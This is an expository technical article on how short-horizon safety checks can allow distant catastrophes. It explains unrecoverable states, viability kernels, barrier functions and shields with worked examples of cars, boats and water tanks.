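# The butterfly effect in safety specifications: how locally safe actions can lead to distant catastrophes and what local constraints can guarantee

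## What is a butterfly effect in a safety specification?

A safety specification states exactly what must never happen while a system runs, such as a car hitting something or a tank overflowing. In practice, somebody has to turn that statement into a check on the system's next move, and the check covers only the near future. A butterfly effect is one way this can fail. Every move passes its check and nothing bad happens for a while, but an early move that looked harmless has removed the last way to avoid a later disaster.

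Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight at a wall 50 m away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes v²/2b metres, here 400/10 = 40, so the car can still stop with 10 m to spare. Its only safety rule, applied once a second, forbids touching the wall within the next second. The car holds its speed, which the rule allows, and a second later it is 30 m from the wall but still needs 40 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from there, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

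| Time | Distance to the wall | One-second rule | Can the car still stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 50 m | permits holding speed | yes |
| 1 s | 30 m | permits holding speed | no |
| 2 s | 10 m | forbids every action | no |

To stop in time, the car must start braking within the first half second, while it still has at least 40 m left. The rule first forbids an action 1.5 seconds later, when only 10 m are left and the car would travel 17.5 m in the next second even under full braking.

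Control engineers and computer scientists share a few terms for describing such cases. The *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For the car, this is its distance and speed together, because 30 m is too short to stop from 20 m/s but more than enough from 10 m/s, where stopping takes 10 m. How the car got there makes no difference. An *action* is whatever the system can choose at a step, here how hard to brake. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "hold speed until 45 m, then brake fully", which would have worked. The *horizon* of a check or a guarantee is how far into the future it reaches, and a horizon with no end is *unbounded*.

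"Never touch the wall" is a valid specification with an unbounded horizon. The problem comes from replacing it with the one-second rule. That rule is a *local constraint*, which one can check from the present state and the next action, or over a short fixed look-ahead. At 30 m the car is in an *unrecoverable state*, where nothing bad has happened yet but no available actions are guaranteed to prevent it.

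### Where the name comes from

The phrase "butterfly effect" entered this subject through self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed driving rules for automated vehicles and used the phrase to warn that an action which looks innocent now might lead to a catastrophe in the far future. They later gave the example of a chain of events that ends in an accident after ten minutes of driving, and they dismissed checking every possible future by brute force. Such a check would be infeasible, because a car that chose among three actions once a second would have about 10²⁸⁶ possible sequences of actions over those ten minutes, not counting what other drivers might do.

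Later that year, Amnon Shashua, who runs the driving-technology company Mobileye, gave a more everyday example in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017). An aggressive merge makes the car behind brake, swerve into another lane and cause a collision there, while the merging car may drive on undamaged. Unlike in the wall example, the harm can fall on somebody else and can depend on how other people respond.

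The image is older and comes from meteorology. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, traces it to a 1972 talk in which Edward Lorenz of MIT asked whether a butterfly's wingbeat in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz was concerned with the limits of forecasting: disturbances too small to observe can grow until they spoil the prediction of a whole weather system. The driving sense shares only the long delay, because an aggressive merge is not a tiny disturbance and school physics is enough to predict the crash into the wall. The name is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests that the disaster was unforeseeable when often nobody had looked far enough ahead.

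### Safety and liveness

"Never touch the wall" is what computer scientists call a safety property, a specification stating that something will not happen. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that a program eventually finishes. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced safety properties informally, for programs in which several processes run at once. Lamport defined safety precisely in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later, according to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024).

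Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as the set of runs that are acceptable. (If a run stops, its last state simply repeats.) Then P is a safety property if every unacceptable run satisfies

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any endless continuation. In words, if a run breaks the specification, the break shows in some finite opening stretch, and nothing that follows can mend it. Once the car has touched the wall, no later good driving makes it true that the car never touched the wall.

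For a liveness property the position is reversed. Every finite opening stretch α, however discouraging, still has some continuation that satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha\;\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The car eventually reaches the town" is a liveness property. A car that has been parked for a thousand hours might still get there, so no finite record can prove that the property has failed. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and most things people want from a machine have both parts. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the safety part of "reach the town without hitting anything" but not the liveness part.

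Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of users who share a computer resource. "No user waits forever" is a liveness property, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is a safety property, because a record that runs past the maximum is enough to show whether a user waited too long.

A violation of a safety property must show within a finite number of events, i, but the definition sets no upper limit on i. This matters for butterfly effects because those events may span a second or a century, so a short check is not necessarily sufficient, even for a safety property.

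The other feature is that i marks the point where the violation becomes visible, which may come well after it became unavoidable. This is because β ranges over all sequences one could write down, including physically impossible ones. When the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, β can still be a continuation in which the car stands still in the next instant, so by the formal definition no violation has occurred yet.

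*Reactive Safety* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011) addresses this gap by distinguishing what the system controls from what its surroundings do to it. Its example is a coffee machine with two requirements. After somebody presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at once or eventually start brewing. After somebody presses the emergency button, it must stop brewing at once and for good. If the machine takes an order, signals no failure and lets the order wait, a user can press the emergency button before brewing starts, and the machine must then break one of the requirements. Ehlers and Finkbeiner call the point where the order is left waiting a violation starting node. Any machine whose behaviour includes such a node will break the specification for some sequence of button presses. The node corresponds to the 30 m mark in front of the wall, except that the machine can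 still meet both requirements if nobody presses the emergency button before brewing starts.

Their repair constrains only the next step. As they state it, the machine must answer every order with an immediate failure message, though their formula also allows it to brew in the very next cycle. Either way, the repair replaces a demand about the indefinite future with one that an observer can check immediately.

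For a lot of software, it is enough to check each step just before it happens. Schneider studied monitors, which are programs that check another program's steps and halt it just before a forbidden one. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about future steps. One of his examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor records when the program reads a file and from then on halts it if it tries to send a message. This works however long the program runs, because the monitor can always halt the program and a halted program sends nothing.

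Schneider adds that some safety properties have no such monitor. The car example suggests one reason a monitor can fail outside a computer, since halting the driving software does not stop the car. A monitor can protect the car as it protects the file only if a safe action is still available when the monitor steps in, and at 30 m there is none.

### Other routes from safe steps to disaster

Besides leading to an unrecoverable state, a series of acceptable steps can end badly because small risks add up. Suppose each trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash, and a rule accepts any trip at or below that risk. The rule accepts every trip, but over 1,000 trips the chance of at least one fatal crash is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. No single trip was the mistake, and a car that has survived 700 trips faces the same odds on the next one as on the first. Small harms also add up, but with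 certainty. If a rule lets a factory release one kilogram of a lasting poison into a lake each day, and a tonne kills the fish, then a factory that releases the full amount will kill them in 1,000 days without breaking the rule.

Chaos, or sensitivity to tiny differences, is another separate matter, and Lorenz's butterfly is the right picture for it. Palmer reports Lorenz's observation that errors in forecasting the position and strength of low-pressure systems tend to double every three days or so. Suppose a ship is on a course that should clear a storm by 100 km two weeks from now. If the forecast starts with a 5 km error in the storm's position and the error keeps doubling at that rate, it reaches 160 km by day fifteen. A plan that was safe for the state the forecasters measured may therefore be fatal for the true state, even though the two were almost the same on the day of departure.

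Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A car that always keeps its stopping distance clear will not end up 30 m from a wall and unable to stop, but if its brakes fail on one trip in 1,000, its total risk is the same as before. A cap on the total, whether of risk over the car's life or of poison in the lake, prevents the accumulation. It would not have shown the driver in front of the wall that he was in danger, because his chance of crashing within the next second was zero. Halving the error in the ship's first measurement extends the useful forecast by about three days, so the captain does better to take a new forecast every morning and correct the course. Frequent correction does not help a car that has no room left to brake.

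A guarantee looks most attainable in the case of the unrecoverable state, because for some systems an argument about single steps covers runs of any length. Lamport's 1977 paper gives an example in which one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another takes them out. The number n in the buffer must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attaches a condition to each point in the program, then shows that the conditions hold at the start and that any single step from a state that satisfies them leads to another that does. This proves the result for however long the program runs, without a search through the possible runs.

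"The car has not touched the wall" fails that test, because it is true at 30 m but false two seconds later whatever the driver does. A condition that also took account of speed might pass. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors say they have constructed conditions of this sort for traffic as a whole, using local constraints on the short-term future to guarantee safety for the entire future. By "safety" they mean that the car never causes an accident for which it is to blame. A motorway is much less predictable than a buffer, since it has other drivers and cars whose brakes wear out. Can short-horizon rules guarantee safety indefinitely there as well, and what assumptions would that require?

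## Why can a plan not be checked one step at a time?

A one-step check tests only whether the next state is allowed. A safe plan must stay within a smaller set, the states from which the system can remain in allowed states forever. The other allowed states are unrecoverable, and a one-step check lets a plan enter them.

The robotics version of this idea is the inevitable collision state, which Fraichard and Asama define in *Inevitable collision states* as one from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever path it follows. Whether a state qualifies depends on how both the robot and the obstacles move. A spot on a level crossing is harmless when no train is near, but it is an inevitable collision state when an approaching train is 10 m away. Fraichard and Asama apply the idea to a robot with limited sensors in a partly known place, which must avoid any state where an obstacle it has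 not yet seen could make a collision inevitable. Similarly, a driver in fog must go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see.

LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* works out the simplest case, a point that moves along a line and can accelerate or brake by at most one unit. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the region of inevitable collision extends v²/2 in front of each obstacle. For the same obstacle, that is 2 units at speed 2 and 50 units at speed 10. The region's shape is harder to predict for a robot that moves in two dimensions, because it can swerve around a small obstacle. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no actions can save it once it is inside, the whole interior belongs to the region, however far away the nearest rock is. So does any state outside the cave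 from which the aeroplane cannot avoid flying in.

LaValle's region does not include systems that are merely stuck. A car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley is outside the region because it can still stop and stay there forever. Its failure to get anywhere is a problem of liveness rather than safety.

The same gap appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, write g(s, a) = 1 if action a is safe in state s, and compare two constraints:

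$$\Pr\{g(s_t,a_t)=1\} \ge 1-\delta$$

$$\Pr\{g(s_\tau,a_\tau)=1 \;\text{ for all } \tau \text{ from } t \text{ to } T\} \ge 1-\delta$$

Here δ is a small tolerated probability of failure and T is the last step of the run. Wachi and his co-authors call the upper constraint instantaneous and the lower one long-term, and point out that a learner can satisfy the instantaneous constraint at one step and have no safe action at the next. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming that every state has a known safe action. They object that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action when travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Their method instead assumes that the learner knows a cautious policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, under which the state changes only a little at each step. The further the learner departs from that policy, the more pessimistic its estimate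 of future safety becomes.

### Working backwards from the harm

If the number of states is finite, one can find the unrecoverable ones by starting from the harm and working back. Begin with all the allowed states and call this set S(0). Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set, then do the same with what remains, and repeat until a round removes nothing. In symbols,

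$$S(k+1)=\{\,s\in S(k)\;:\;\exists a\;\forall w\;\; f(s,a,w)\in S(k)\,\}$$

where a is an action available in state s, w is anything the surroundings might do, and f(s, a, w) is the state that results. The order of "there is an a" and "for every w" matters, because the system has to commit itself to an action before it knows what the surroundings will do. S(k) contains the states from which the system can be sure of staying allowed for k more steps.

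Suppose a boat works on a lake that drains into a river, and the river runs over a weir that would destroy the boat. The boat's engine is too weak to bring it back upstream. The only forbidden state is going over the weir.

| Where the boat is | What the crew can do, and where it may lead | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour | stay: harbour; sail out: lake | never |
| Lake | return: harbour; enter the river: calm reach | never |
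| Jetty | stay moored: jetty; cast off: gorge | never |
| Calm reach | steer for the jetty: jetty or gorge; drift: gorge | round 3 |
| Gorge | drop anchor: gorge or rapids; drift: rapids | round 2 |
| Rapids | steer or drift: weir | round 1 |
| Weir | forbidden | at the start |

Round 1 removes only the rapids, from which every action leads over the weir. The gorge stays in the set because, at worst, the anchor drags and the boat ends up in the rapids, which were still in the set when the round began. Round 2 removes the gorge, because drifting out of it certainly leads to the rapids, which are no longer in the set, and anchoring may do so. Round 3 removes the calm reach, because a crew that steers for the jetty may miss it in a strong current and be swept into the gorge. Round 4 removes nothing, because a boat in the harbour can stay, a boat on the lake can return and a boat at the jetty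 can remain moored.

The calm reach illustrates the butterfly effect. The water is slow, the weir is three steps away and a jetty is in sight. A crew that checks only whether its next step goes over the weir will find nothing wrong until it is in the rapids, where every action fails the check. With luck, the boat may reach the jetty, or the anchor may hold in the gorge indefinitely. An unrecoverable state is therefore not necessarily an inevitable collision state in the strict sense, because the crew may avoid disaster but cannot be certain of doing so.

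The specification mentioned only the weir. The rounds of backward computation propagate that constraint upstream, banning entry to the rapids, then the gorge, then the calm reach. The crew on the lake ends up with the rule "do not enter the river", which is as local and easy to check as "do not go over the weir" but keeps them safe for ever. So a plan can be checked one step at a time if somebody has first done the backward computation and the check uses the smaller safe set it produces.

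A ban extends back to earlier states until it reaches states with a sure way out, and sometimes there are few of those. Suppose a squall can blow a boat from the lake into the river while it is heading home. Then round 4 removes the lake as well, and the only safe boats are the ones that never leave their moorings. If the moorings can break too, no state survives and nobody can give the guarantee. The result is the same whether the squall comes every week or once a century, because the computation treats every possible event as if it will happen at the worst moment. An engineer who finds this too restrictive has to argue with probabilities instead.

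### When the limit can be trusted

The procedure finds the largest invariant set of allowed states, called the viability kernel. A set is invariant if each state in it has an action that is certain to lead back into the set. Round 1 cannot remove any member of an invariant set, because each member has an action that keeps the system among the allowed states. The whole set is therefore still there when round 2 begins, and the same argument applies to every later round. Once a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, so the system can stay among them forever. The remaining states are therefore an invariant set that contains all the others. Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, use an algorithm for finding the kernel in problems of optimal control (how best to steer a system)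 over an unbounded horizon.

With N allowed states, at most N rounds can remove anything, since each such round removes at least one state. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a proof for finite systems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The procedure can sometimes finish even with infinitely many states. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves, for a class of linear systems with uncertain behaviour, that the computation is complete as soon as one round leaves the set unchanged.

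But there may be no such round, and then the limit can be wrong. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, asked when a controller can keep an uncertain system inside a region forever, knowing which disturbances are possible but not how likely they are. He showed that this is possible for some starting state if and only if the region contains an invariant set. He also showed that if any policy works, one that depends only on the present state works too, so the controller needs no memory or clock. He found systems in which a state passes every round of the computation but is still unrecoverable.

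For example, suppose a person stands in a hall with infinitely many corridors leading off it, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Corridor n is n steps long and ends in a pit, and the person cannot stand still or turn back. For any number of steps, some corridor is long enough for the person to survive that many, so no round removes the hall. But anyone who enters a corridor eventually falls into its pit, so each position in a corridor is removed in some round. The limit contains only the hall, even though every move out of the hall is unsafe.

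According to Bertsekas, such a limit contains the states from which the controller can keep the system in allowed states for any finite number of steps fixed in advance. The policy may have to change with the number of steps, as the choice of corridor does. A state can therefore be safe over every finite horizon without being safe over an unbounded one.

Compactness rules this out. For ordinary sets of numbers or points in space, a set is compact if it is closed (it includes its own edge) and bounded. Bertsekas requires the set of state-action pairs that survives each round to be compact. Suppose a state survives every round, and for each n we pick an action that is good for n steps. If the actions come from a compact set, some of these choices converge to a limiting action. Because the surviving sets are closed and each lies inside the one before, the limiting action belongs to all of them,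 so it is good for every n. In the hall, the choices 1, 2, 3 and so on grow without bound, so they have no limit.

Finite systems always meet the condition, and so do many physical ones. A system meets it if the allowed region and the available controls are closed and bounded, the next state depends continuously on the current state and the control, and disturbances come from a fixed set and are added to the result. A car with limited engine power and braking on a bounded stretch of road would normally qualify. The exception matters more for abstract systems with unlimited choices.

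### Detecting a violation is not preventing it

The backward computation assumes that somebody can choose the action. Many safety mechanisms can only watch and interrupt a system that chooses its own actions. Schneider showed that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only safety properties, which sets an upper limit on what these mechanisms can do. To reach that limit, a monitor must be able to stop the events it watches, an assumption Schneider calls target control.

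A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds a user waits, although such a limit is a safety property. The monitor can halt the program when the time is nearly up, but it cannot stop the clock, so the user goes on waiting. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps, but the user is no better off.

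Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) formalized this observation in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They distinguish controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They require the monitor to stop every run that would break the policy and never to stop a run that complies.

One of their examples is a policy that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent failures or stop the clock, but it can enforce this policy because only a login can break it, and the monitor can refuse logins. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the policy is not yet broken. The fourth tick breaks it, and since the monitor can't prevent that tick, it can only record the violation.

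Basin and his co-authors change the definition of a safety property to fit. Let O be the set of events that the monitor can only observe, σ a physically possible run and σᵢ its first i events. The policy P then has to satisfy

$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i:\;\sigma_i \text{ does not end in } O \;\text{ and }\; \forall\beta:\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

where β ranges over the physically possible continuations. In words, every run that breaks the policy must contain a moment at which an event the monitor could have prevented makes compliance impossible. They prove that a monitor exists if and only if the policy meets this condition, an empty run complies, and a computer can decide which openings of a run still have a compliant continuation. Schneider's condition was necessary but not sufficient, whereas these are both.

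The restriction to physically possible continuations closes a gap in the older definition, which counted the car speeding towards the wall as safe until it hit the wall. Under the new definition, the property is already lost when the car can no longer stop. A monitor could refuse the action that brings the car to that point, but it would need information about stopping distances to recognise that action. The third condition covers this requirement, and it can be hard to meet. For policies described by automata with a fixed number of states, Basin and his co-authors show that a computer can always decide whether a monitor exists, although the worst cases may take impractically long. If the automata also have an unlimited stack of memory, no general method can decide whether a monitor exists.

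Refusing every request would prevent late deliveries, but it would also stop runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time, violating the requirement that the monitor leave compliant runs alone. Schneider had already noted that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but may forbid acceptable behaviour and, in the extreme case, forbids everything. Barring the crew from the river has the same drawback, because on some days the crew would have reached the jetty.

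If a policy is unenforceable as it stands, one can still look for the largest part of it that is enforceable. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey a theory that does this for systems such as factories and communication networks. A supervisor can disable some events but has no influence over others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically occur, K a set of desired sequences, K̄ all the openings of sequences in K, and Σᵤ the uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

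$$\bar{K}\,\Sigma_u\cap L\subseteq\bar{K}$$

That is, if an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable opening, the result must also be acceptable. If K fails this test, it still has a unique largest controllable part, which may be empty. If the supervisor can refuse requests but cannot force a delivery, the largest controllable part of the delivery policy contains no requests.

Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, which could stand for two driverless vehicles in a factory. Each door is for one animal only, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's, between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never meet, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms, room 2 for the cat and room 4 for the mouse.

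Suppose the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3. They have not met, but the door between them is the one that nobody can close, so the supervisor must never let them reach these positions. If the cat is in room 0 instead, its two exits lead to rooms 1 and 3, and the mouse's only exit leads to room 0. The supervisor can keep them apart by closing all three doors, but then neither can ever return to its starting room. The supervisor must therefore intervene even earlier, when the cat is about to leave its starting room. In Ramadge and Wonham's solution, whichever animal moves first may roam within limits while the other stays locked in.

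### The cost of looking at every state

Ramadge and Wonham find the largest controllable part by repeated removal, much as in the boat example. If an automaton with m states describes what can happen and one with n states describes what is desired, the computation takes at most mn rounds, but m grows exponentially with the number of components. A machine that is idle, working or broken has three states, so ten independent machines have 59,049 joint states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Splitting the problem can help when all the requirements are safety properties, because one can then find the largest controllable part for each requirement separately and keep the sequences that belong to every part.

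Quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed, also make checking harder, because the usual approach is to lay a grid over them and treat each cell as a state. With 100 values per quantity, one car on a straight road needs 10,000 cells for its position and speed. Three cars, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, need 10²⁴. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that on a grid of finite resolution, existing algorithms for viability kernels can classify unsafe states as safe. Its own method avoids this error at any resolution, though it still needs a grid and may miss some safe states if the grid is coarse. In his textbook, LaValle reports that planners for moving robots generally do not compute the region of inevitable collision, because it is too complicated.

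Any invariant set that contains the starting state is enough to keep a system safe, even if it leaves out many other safe states, and it may be much simpler to describe than the whole kernel. Bertsekas gives an early example for linear systems whose controls and disturbances are confined to ellipsoids. If feedback can make the undisturbed system settle down, and the controls are strong enough, then a simple feedback rule can keep the system within some ellipsoid of states forever. A computer can find both the ellipsoid and the rule efficiently by repeating a matrix calculation, without listing individual states.

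## Which local rules guarantee safety for ever?

A system stays safe for ever if it starts inside an invariant set and takes only actions that are certain to keep it there. Barrier functions, shields and safety filters all rely on this fact. The proof is short. Let S be the set, and let s₀, s₁, s₂… be the states the system passes through.

1. The first state, s₀, is in S by assumption.
2. Suppose sₜ is in S. Because S is invariant, at least one action is certain to lead back into S, so the rule always leaves the system something to do. Whichever permitted action it takes, sₜ₊₁ is in S.
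3. By induction every state is in S, and S contains only allowed states.

Because t has no upper limit, the horizon is unbounded, even though each check covers only one step. Lamport's proof about the buffer has the same form. The one-second rule in front of the wall fails at line 2, because the set of states not touching the wall is not invariant.

A driver, a planner or a learning program can pick any action that leads back into S, for any reason, and the proof still holds.

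### Nagumo's theorem

The induction needs a next step, but a real car moves continuously and has no next instant. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo supplied a continuous version in 1942. Suppose the state x changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), the set S is closed, and from each starting state the system can follow exactly one course. Then a system that starts in S stays there for ever if and only if

$$f(x)\in T_S(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ on the boundary of } S$$

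Here T_S(x) is the tangent cone, the set of directions that point into S or run along its boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that only boundary points need checking, since every direction is acceptable in the interior. A system that moves continuously can't leave S without first reaching the boundary.

Engineers usually describe S by a number h(x) that is non-negative inside S and negative outside. If h is continuously differentiable and its gradient is not zero where h = 0, the theorem takes the simpler form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give in *Control Barrier Functions*:

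$$S \text{ is invariant}\;\Longleftrightarrow\; \frac{dh}{dt}\ge 0 \;\text{ wherever } h=0$$

The left side is a statement about all future time, and the right side is about single instants at the edge.

The test does not guarantee safety if the gradient of h vanishes where h = 0, a case the theorem excludes. Suppose a car drives at a wall at constant speed v, and h = d³, where d is the distance to the wall. This h is non-negative exactly when d is. Its gradient, 3d², is zero at the wall, so its rate of change, −3d²v, is also zero there. The car therefore passes the test but still crashes.

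The system's path from a given state may also not be unique. If x grows at the rate 2√|x| and S is the set x ≤ 0, the rate at the edge is zero, so the system passes the test. A system at x = 0 can stay there, but it can also follow x = t² and leave S at once. To rule this out, *Characterizing Safety* (2019) assumes that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that f changes by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in x.

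If the system has controls, such as a brake or a steering wheel, the question becomes whether they can keep it in the set S. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding condition that, at each boundary point, some available control must make dh/dt ≥ 0.

### Control barrier functions

A controller that followed only Nagumo's condition could ignore the edge until it got there, and would then have to react perfectly. Ames and his co-authors use a condition that applies throughout S. A function h is a control barrier function if in every state some available control u achieves

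$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h)$$

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. If α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

Their theorem states that any Lipschitz continuous controller that meets the condition makes S invariant, again provided that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. Conversely, they show that if S is compact and some Lipschitz continuous controller can keep the system in S, then h is a control barrier function. The condition also helps when noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside S. Outside S, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise, which brings the system back towards S.

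For the car and the wall, take

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop with maximum deceleration b. If the car decelerates at u, then d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate u, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-v+\frac{v}{b}\,u=-v\left(1-\frac{u}{b}\right)$$

At h = 0 this must not be negative, which for a moving car requires u = b. So the rule forces full braking exactly when the spare distance runs out. The car then follows the edge of the set, keeping h at zero, and stops at the wall.

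With α(h) = γh, the rule is gentler and acts earlier, requiring u ≥ b(1 − γh/v). At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, braking starts 60 m from the wall, and a car still doing 20 m/s at 50 m must brake at at least 2.5 m/s². With γ = 4 per second, braking starts at 45 m and builds up more abruptly. An older kind of barrier condition required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in S, which would make the car brake fully whenever it moved towards a wall, even one a kilometre away.

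The obvious choice, h = d, does not work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain u. When the condition fails, no brake setting can restore it at that instant, because the brake changes the speed and only later the distance. Control engineers say that d has relative degree two, meaning that u first appears in its second derivative.

A common remedy is to define a second function, h₁ = dh/dt + γh, and keep both h and h₁ non-negative. For h = d and γ = 1 per second, this gives the rule v ≤ d. Braking affects h₁, but the rule still ignores how strong the brakes are. It allows a speed of 20 m/s at 20 m from the wall, where stopping takes 40 m and continuing to obey the rule would take four times the available braking. Wang and his co-authors find the same fault when they simulate a car on a race track. The set of states that this method counts as safe includes many from which the car cannot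 stay on the track.

The same technique can turn a requirement about a later event into one that a controller can check continuously. Ames and his co-authors describe a two-legged robot that must put its foot on a stepping stone at the end of each stride. The controller keeps the moving foot inside one circle and outside another throughout the stride, and the circles are placed so that the foot can then only land on the stone.

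### The same rule in discrete time

A computer acts at intervals, so it needs a condition on the next state:

$$h(s_{k+1})\ge\beta(h(s_k))$$

Here β is strictly increasing with β(0) = 0, for example β(h) = h/2, which lets the system use up at most half its remaining margin per step. The least demanding version asks only that h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ 0, which is the induction rule again. Applied once a second to the car at 50 m and 20 m/s, it gives:

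| Braking during the next second | Distance afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | h afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 30 m | 40 m | −10 m: forbidden |
| half (2.5 m/s²) | 31.25 m | 30.6 m | 0.6 m: permitted |
| full (5 m/s²) | 32.5 m | 22.5 m | 10 m: permitted |

This rule looks one second ahead, like the rule that let the car crash, but it forbids the fatal choice at the first step. The two rules differ only in the set they check against. Wang and his co-authors add that engineers should consider what happens between checks, since a system could leave the set and return before the next check.

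### Inside and outside the viability kernel

From any state in the viability kernel, a local rule without memory is enough to guarantee safety. For each state in the kernel, the rule selects one action that is certain to keep the system in the kernel. By induction, following this rule keeps the system safe for ever without any forecast.

No rule can guarantee safety for ever from a state outside the kernel. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for systems with random outcomes. For any memoryless policy, let R be the set of allowed states from which the policy avoids failure with probability one. From a state in R, the policy can't take an action that might lead out of R, because that would bring some chance of failure. R is therefore an invariant set, and since the kernel contains every invariant set, a state outside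 the kernel can't be in R. A policy with memory would not help either, as Bertsekas had already shown for worst-case disturbances.

They also prove that "take only actions certain to lead back into the kernel" is the loosest rule of its kind that guarantees safety. Any memoryless policy that breaks it at a state in the kernel has a positive chance of eventually failing from that state.

Short-range checks are enough only because the long-range reasoning was done once, when the set was found. The braking distance v²/2b already accounts for the whole braking manoeuvre, so a car that computes it each second does not have to simulate the rest of the drive.

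### Shields for learning systems

A program that learns by trial and error will try bad actions, so it can benefit from such a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a *shield* before learning starts. They combine the safety specification with a simplified finite model of the surroundings and treat the result as a game that the surroundings win if the specification is violated. The states from which the system can always win form an invariant set. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

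The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the state includes the time since the last switch as well as the water level. The game has 602 states.

The resulting shield doesn't let the learner open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is within the safe range, but opening the valve then commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which at 2 litres a second with no outflow brings it to the forbidden 100. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it may open again.

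Alshiekh and his co-authors prove that the shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the simplified model would make that action dangerous whatever the learner did next. Both proofs assume that the model is right about what the environment can do. The shield must stay on after training, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the mistakes that the shield always corrected.

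### Filters with a backup policy

Designers often cannot compute the whole kernel but do know a manoeuvre that ends in safety, such as braking to a standstill. A *safety filter* can use this manoeuvre as a backup policy. Before each action, it simulates the proposed action followed by the backup. If the simulated run stays within the allowed states and ends in a known invariant set, such as standing still in front of the wall, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup.

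A finite simulation can guarantee safety for ever if it ends in an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system can always stay within. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves this by induction. At each step, the filter has a stored sequence of controls that ends in an invariant set. It accepts a new action only if that action comes with another such sequence. Otherwise, it carries out the next control in the stored one.

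A backup policy also gives a barrier function. Ames et al. define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if it started the backup at x. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall and the backup is full braking, so the margin is smallest when the car stops. That smallest margin is d − v²/2b, the same function as before.

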